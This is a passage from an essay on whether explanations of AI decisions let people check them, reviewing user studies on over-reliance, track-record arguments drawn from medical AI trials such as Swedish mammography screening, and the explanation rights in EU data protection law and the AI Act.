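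One of the unclear entries concerns logic questions from the LSAT law school test, where Fok and Weld say the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested LSAT questions again, using explanations from a language model. People who saw these explanations got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer. The published rates imply that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI. Perhaps the newer explanations made the logic easier to check, which would fit the thesis. But people who saw them still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

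People can also work well with a system whose answers they cannot check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better an adviser's confidence separated them, the more often the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, whose thesis is only about explanations, but it means that complementary performance is possible without checkable reasons.

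Fok and Weld also claim that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as long as the user can confirm the answer. Their table can't support this, because it doesn't record which explanations were faithful. They do cite two studies in which people decided no better with readable models than with explanations added afterwards. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time how a system tends to behave, and can help developers and auditors. The applicant with a question about her postcode is closer to an auditor, so the claim doesn't apply to her.

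### Five experiments with mazes

The best evidence for the thesis comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to pick the correct one of four possible exits from a maze, and a supposed AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

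The researchers used no real AI and generated the suggestions and paths themselves, so the paths could not be faithful. The paths still helped people, which supports the claim about faithfulness better than anything in Fok and Weld's table.

The small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the large ones 50 by 50. The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions in the first situation than in the second, with a range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model:

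| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path, drawn path | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No path, drawn path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No path, drawn path | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path, drawn path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, drawn path | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus, 50-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

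The differences are probably in log-odds. If so, a difference of 1.74 means that drawing the path on a large maze cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about six.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by weighing the effort of each option against its benefits. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's path or simply accept its answer. Accepting takes no effort but sometimes gives the wrong exit. Checking the path takes only slightly less work than solving a small maze, so showing the path has little effect there, but it takes much less work than solving a large one, so more people check. A written list of turns, such as "left, up, right", contains the same information as the drawn path but takes much longer to follow, and people who received it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation. Over-reliance fell when a larger bonus made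 checking more worthwhile.

This could explain why so many earlier explanations failed. If reading an explanation takes as long as reading the passage it explains, the reader gains little by checking it. This account fits the large mazes best. For the small mazes, the range is too wide to show that the path made no difference. For the medium mazes, the path may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

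In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people rarely follow an AI they know is wrong. But a real system that could mark its own mistakes this reliably would usually correct them instead.

The last experiment measured how much participants valued the path by offering them 100 credits to work without it or fewer credits to work with it. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

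### How long checking takes

A maze path needs only a glance, whereas rules take time to read. In an early study, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured which features of a set of rules slow people down. They recruited 600 people and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. Participants read rules about an alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, along with some facts and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed. The aliens were there to stop anyone from relying on what they already knew. On average, each change to the rules added this many seconds:

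| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more term in a line's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Some rules defined a new concept, such as "windy" for "the alien is coughing or checking the news", and then used it in later lines. Surprisingly, participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the condition each time, and they liked those rules better. A lender that approves "customers in good standing" and defines the phrase elsewhere may therefore make its decisions slower to check.

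Complexity had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because Narayanan and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed and removed those who failed the practice questions. A hurried customer given a complex explanation might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also asked people what would happen if the facts changed. Answering took them 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out the recommendation for the original facts. A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have got her the loan, so a lender could save her some of the hardest work by telling her.

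In all these tasks, participants checked only whether a recommendation followed from the rules. They could not check whether the rules described the alien correctly.

### When the reader can't solve the problem

Explanations should be most useful to people who could not have found the answer themselves, but those people are also the easiest to mislead. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, undergraduates judged answers well without a justification and did no better with one. Language models that had to judge without reasoning step by step improved from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when given a justification.

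Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in this position. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one judged correctly. Different groups saw different material with the answer:

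| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the chain of thought accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and they judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly overall, the same as those who saw both sides. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points, and of right ones by nearly 14. Each figure rests on about 100 judgments,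 so the two-sided version's advantage on wrong answers could also be due to chance.

When participants found a chain of thought helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which ones had helped could therefore end up with explanations that make errors harder to catch.

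People who knew the subject judged answers much more accurately. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they already knew the solution judged 80 per cent of answers correctly, while people who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A school leaver may therefore be unable to check an explanation that a physicist can check in a minute, however long she spends on it.

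### Putting the evidence within reach

For questions of fact, a reader often needs a source more than an argument. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI fact-checker. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The system gave a verdict of true or false with a degree of certainty, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

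Everyone judged eight claims, which combined right and wrong verdicts with high and low certainty. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw neither:

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
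| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. This may have been a sensible way to save time, since they caught about as many errors, but they would be more easily misled by an explanation that quoted its sources selectively.

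Warren and colleagues credit much of this success to the documents, but their experiment can't establish that because every participant had access to them. Almost everyone did open at least one document, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources at most 28 per cent of the time, and only about 7 per cent in one study of health questions. Opening a box on the same page takes less effort than visiting a website and searching it for the relevant passage, but the fact-checking task may also have made people more careful.

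Participants could also avoid a decision by choosing "do more research", since they didn't have to do any. They declined more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers, gave people a search engine, and measured how much of the false material ended up in their finished work.

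Even with a document open, the reader has to judge whether it is reliable. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources and told participants to assume that the sources were reasonably reliable. Many still tried to work out where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints this experiment, recommends judging explanations separately on faithfulness, on how understandable people find them and on whether they help people achieve their goals. The fact-checking results are relevant to the last two, since participants rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation but made no better use of the system's advice when they had them.

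### Wanting to check

People who can check an answer may still decide not to. In the fact-checking experiment, those who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less. Designers can force people to slow down, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. They also report that people performed best with the designs they liked least.

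Feedback may be a better way to encourage people to check answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combining explanations with feedback on the correct answer looked promising. People who learn that they have just accepted a wrong answer have a reason to check the next one, and may learn where the system makes mistakes. The evidence is tentative because the original researchers did not design their studies to compare feedback with no feedback.

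The maze experiments suggest that people also weigh what is at stake. Someone might spend a week checking the scoring formula that denied them a mortgage, but not an afternoon checking one that denied them a cheap phone contract. But when a loan officer handles a hundred files a day, every check takes up his time, while his mistakes mostly hurt the applicants. A lender that wants him to check would have to give him time to do it and reward him for finding errors.

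### When there is nothing to check yet

Some decisions depend on events that haven't happened yet. Four of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table concern predictions about people in the criminal justice system, such as whether someone will reoffend. A judge who knows which features raised a defendant's score still can't check whether he will reoffend.

She can use the scoring rule that Rudin prints to check the defendant's score, correcting his age if it is wrong and adding up the points again. But even if 73.1 per cent is exactly the right risk for his score, a prediction of arrest will be wrong for about 27 of every 100 people who share it, and the explanation doesn't show whether he is one of them.

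An explanation can still expose a glaring fault. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because systems often make bad decisions for plausible reasons. A system can also be right for a bad reason. The doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis, and even if she doesn't, she has to examine the scan from scratch.

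The same uncertainty is a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical files will repay, and only one does, then under this definition the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether he could have expected the AI to do better than he would have alone, given what he knew at the time. To judge that, he needs to know how often he and the system have each been right about similar applicants, which he can't learn from an explanation of one score.

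## Whether a good track record is enough

Some philosophers think that a loan officer needs no explanation of a system's scores if he knows from careful testing that the system is usually right. In their view, this track record gives him good grounds for relying on the system, and insisting on reasons he can check may only leave him with a worse one.

### The argument from reliability

Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without understanding exactly how they work. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), the ethicist Alex John London used such cases in 2019 to argue that where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable AI system over a more accurate one can harm patients, because doctors will miss diseases or order unnecessary tests. People also explain their own decisions badly, so he saw no reason to hold machines to a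 higher standard.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a theory that fits this argument, called computational reliabilism, which they first applied to computer simulations. It builds on the older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone can trust a thermometer reading without knowing why mercury expands. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the theory to medicine, arguing that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose that a reliable program recommends. They write that the theory "makes no attempts to solve" the problem of opacity.

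Jocelyn Maclure makes a political objection based on John Rawls's idea of public reason. Roughly, this idea requires people who hold power over others to justify its use with reasons those others could accept. Maclure thinks an opaque system can't meet this standard. Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that institutions already supply such reasons for drugs. Regulators review trials, health services compare costs and benefits, and professional bodies write guidelines, without requiring anyone to know how a drug works. Da Silva argues that they could do the same for AI, at least for lower-risk tools, but wants regular outside audits and, for now, stricter standards of evidence for systems that keep learning after their release.

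The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas an accuracy test measures how often a program's output matches the known answers in stored cases. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk did well on stored cases but would have been dangerous in use. The researchers found the problem by reading the model. A trial might also have revealed it, but only after some patients had come to harm.

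Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well in varied populations and would improve patients' long-term health, but whose inputs get a bizarre SHAP explanation. He would keep it on the market and have researchers study the oddity. This is reasonable, but only because he stipulates that following the tool's advice improves health. Nobody had evidence that following the pneumonia model's advice did so, and the odd entry for asthma was the sign that something was wrong with that model.

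Durán's theory also requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate crime. But experts can apply this condition only if they know what a program relies on. Otherwise, they would have seen nothing wrong with a classifier that recognised horses in photographs, and would have missed that it relied on the watermark. Someone therefore has to examine the system's grounds, though not every user needs to.

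### A trial with patients and a test without them

The best evidence for relying on a track record comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

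| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate of cancers missed at screening by more than 20 per cent. It succeeded, since the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12 per cent fall as a finding, but it could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that screening with AI found a higher share of cancers. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

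In total, 65 more cancers were found in the AI group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, many of the extra ones would presumably have been found later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused problems doesn't help the woman who has it, and two years of follow-up can't show how often this happened. The researchers plan to study later screening rounds.

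A health service could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence without being able to explain the network. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Lund University confirms that the AI's marks were meant to support detection. Radiologists could look at a marked area and judge it for themselves, so the trial did not test a system whose output people had to take on trust. The trial can't separate the benefit of these marks from the benefit of the risk ratings, so it supports the use of checkable evidence as much as it supports doing without such evidence.

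Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has more striking results, but from a weaker test. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts working on a case together. The system chooses questions and tests, then commits to a diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the patient is also simulated, by a language model that holds the case record and reveals findings when asked.

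Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Science in October, reports that the company's system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while general physicians were right on 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. These physicians could use reference materials. In the 2025 version of the study, physicians could not, and they got only 19.9 per cent right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The doctors or cases may also have differed, but the size of the system's lead clearly depends on the conditions under which the physicians work.

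EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. A study described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) comes somewhat closer to practice. Researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study couldn't show whether using the model would have made them healthier.

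### One case, and a changing world

In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI called back roughly 790 women who did not have cancer, along with the 338 who did. A woman who was called back had about a 30 per cent chance of having cancer. That is a good reason to have further tests, and she can see this without an explanation of how the network works. The further tests will then show whether she has cancer, whereas a refused borrower gets no comparable test.

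A reliabilist can reply that all evidence about one person comes from other people, and that even a doctor relies on experience with earlier patients. This is right, but a borrower may know something about her own case that the system's track record does not reflect. Suppose a lender's system is right about 90 per cent of applicants, but it refuses her because of a missed payment that her bank had mislaid. She cannot tell from the 90 per cent figure that a letter from her bank explaining the mistake would matter. If the lender tells her that it refused her because of a missed payment, she knows to send the letter.

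Records also go out of date. The Swedish women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the full results appeared in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. Aspirin is still the same drug that was tested in old trials, but a hospital may install a new version of its software or buy a different scanner. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

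Da Silva's audits would address this by triggering a review when performance falls outside a set range. That works well when the right answers are known quickly. But a lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record may look fine even if its system starts refusing good applicants.

### Predictions that the user can check

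In *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, Patil and Heinrichs propose a way to get evidence about a single case without examining the system's inner workings, which is to have the system also predict things the user already knows. For example, a network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex from the same scan. The doctor can check those two predictions right away, though she can't yet check the diagnosis. If the network predicts that an 80-year-old woman is a 30-year-old man, the doctor should doubt its Alzheimer's prediction.

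Patil and Heinrichs correctly argue that somewhat independent predictions are unlikely to all be wrong together. But the doctor needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong when the other predictions are right. If the errors were completely independent, she would learn nothing about this from the other predictions. The method works only if whatever makes the diagnosis wrong also tends to make the other predictions wrong, as a blurred scan might.

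Suppose the diagnosis is right for 90 per cent of patients, and the network gets both age and sex right for 80 per cent. The extra predictions could then be informative or useless:

| | Diagnosis right when age and sex are right | Diagnosis right when either is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors tend to occur together | 95% | 70% |
| Errors are independent | 90% | 90% |

A hospital would have to find out from past patients which row it was in. Patil and Heinrichs similarly propose training a second model on cases with known answers to turn the extra predictions into a measure of confidence. So the proposal still relies on the track record, but divides it into groups and shows the doctor which group her patient belongs to.

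They raise several objections themselves. Each diagnosis will need its own extra predictions, and nobody has a general method for choosing them. Adding unrelated tasks can make the main prediction less accurate. The network also remains opaque, which they accept because they suspect the most complex systems will never be explainable.

Another idea is to include a prediction that ought to fail. A lender could try to predict applicants' postcodes from the network's internal summary of their files. If the predictions were no better than guesses, that would be some evidence that postcodes didn't influence decisions. But income and debts usually reveal something about where a person lives, so few lenders would get this result.

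### When only results matter

Buijsman grants the reliabilist standard that a procedure is acceptable if it leads to the right outcome often enough, but argues that this standard still favours explanations. His main point is that a system's accuracy differs from the quality of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, professional recruiters made worse decisions with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort when using the more accurate one.

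A defender of track records can answer that we should test the people and the system together, as the Swedish trial did. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in use, his argument gives no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain. His examples therefore show that accuracy tests are inadequate more clearly than they show that explanations are necessary.

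Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is better. When Tesla's software took the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess the cause. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and a developer who doesn't know why a system failed may not be able to prevent the next failure. Buijsman admits that the hope of using explanations to fix errors is partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to alter a network precisely even when they know what went wrong. A scoring rule or an additive model, though, can sometimes be fixed by changing one entry.

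### What a lender owes the person it refuses

Procedural arguments hold that people are owed reasons even if explanations would not improve any decisions. Buijsman brings several of these arguments together. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, both when they plan how to meet a system's rules and when they hold someone to account afterwards. Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power through AI must be able to show that they do so legitimately. An applicant may also accept every fact in her file and still dispute what the lender concluded from it, but to do so she needs the lender's reasons, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide.

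Taylor shares many of these aims but doubts that a right to explanation is the way to achieve them. Besides the problem of finding reasons in a machine, she thinks such a right would subject lenders to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She recommends judging automated decisions by their effects. If they consistently favour the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, however the system works internally.

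This would help with some complaints. A regulator could compare refusals among similar applicants in different postcodes, and might detect discrimination that no individual explanation would reveal. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well evidence about outcomes can protect a person's control over her own life. Explanations have a clear advantage here, because statistics about other borrowers don't show an applicant what she could change. Taylor's objection that explanations may be unavailable is also weaker in lending than elsewhere, since a lender could probably use a good additive model and lose only a little accuracy.

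Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, object to machine explanations on different grounds. They find that giving reasons in law serves four purposes: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the autonomy of everyone involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Having to write down reasons makes a judge think more carefully, but it has no such effect on a network. They conclude that machine explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous because an explanation can make a bad decision look legitimate.

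That overstates the point about challenging decisions. If the lender accurately reports that a missed payment led to the refusal, the applicant can contest the missed payment, whether or not writing the report made anyone more careful. But the warning about authority is sound, especially for fluent explanations that nobody can check.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI away from decisions that people will want explained. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines every other claim without AI assistance and pays a sizeable portion of them, so a person makes every rejection and can explain it. He also praises a system that suggests tests to doctors who suspect sepsis, since they can explain the diagnosis by the test results alone.

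A lender could copy the insurer by approving strong applications automatically and sending the rest to loan officers. Every refused applicant would then get reasons from a person. But the system would still determine which applications the officers review, and if it marked down certain postcodes, applicants there would be refused more often than equally good applicants elsewhere. An officer could honestly explain each refusal without knowing about this disparity. This approach would resolve the complaint about unexplained refusals, but the lender would still have to audit the automatic approvals.

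### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation no matter how accurate the system is. The dispute over the Austrian telephone contract (case C-203/22) arose under the General Data Protection Regulation and concerned a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice linked the customer's right to an explanation to her ability to contest the decision and to make sure that her data are correct and that the company handles them lawfully. So she must be able to check some of what went into the score. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. A judge may therefore be able to check things that she can't. The judgment doesn't require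 anything like a cryptographic proof that the company has described its procedure truthfully.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply if other EU law already provides it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this article, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Diagnostic software such as the Swedish screening system generally falls outside the article because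 the Act classifies medical devices as high-risk by a different route.

Neither law gives anyone a general right to verify a decision. The data protection right comes closer, because a refused applicant could use it to discover that her file lists as missed a payment she made on time. Article 86 entitles her to understand the main elements of the decision, which may also let her spot such an error. But neither law gives her access to the lender's data on other borrowers, so she could not check whether its criteria are sensible.
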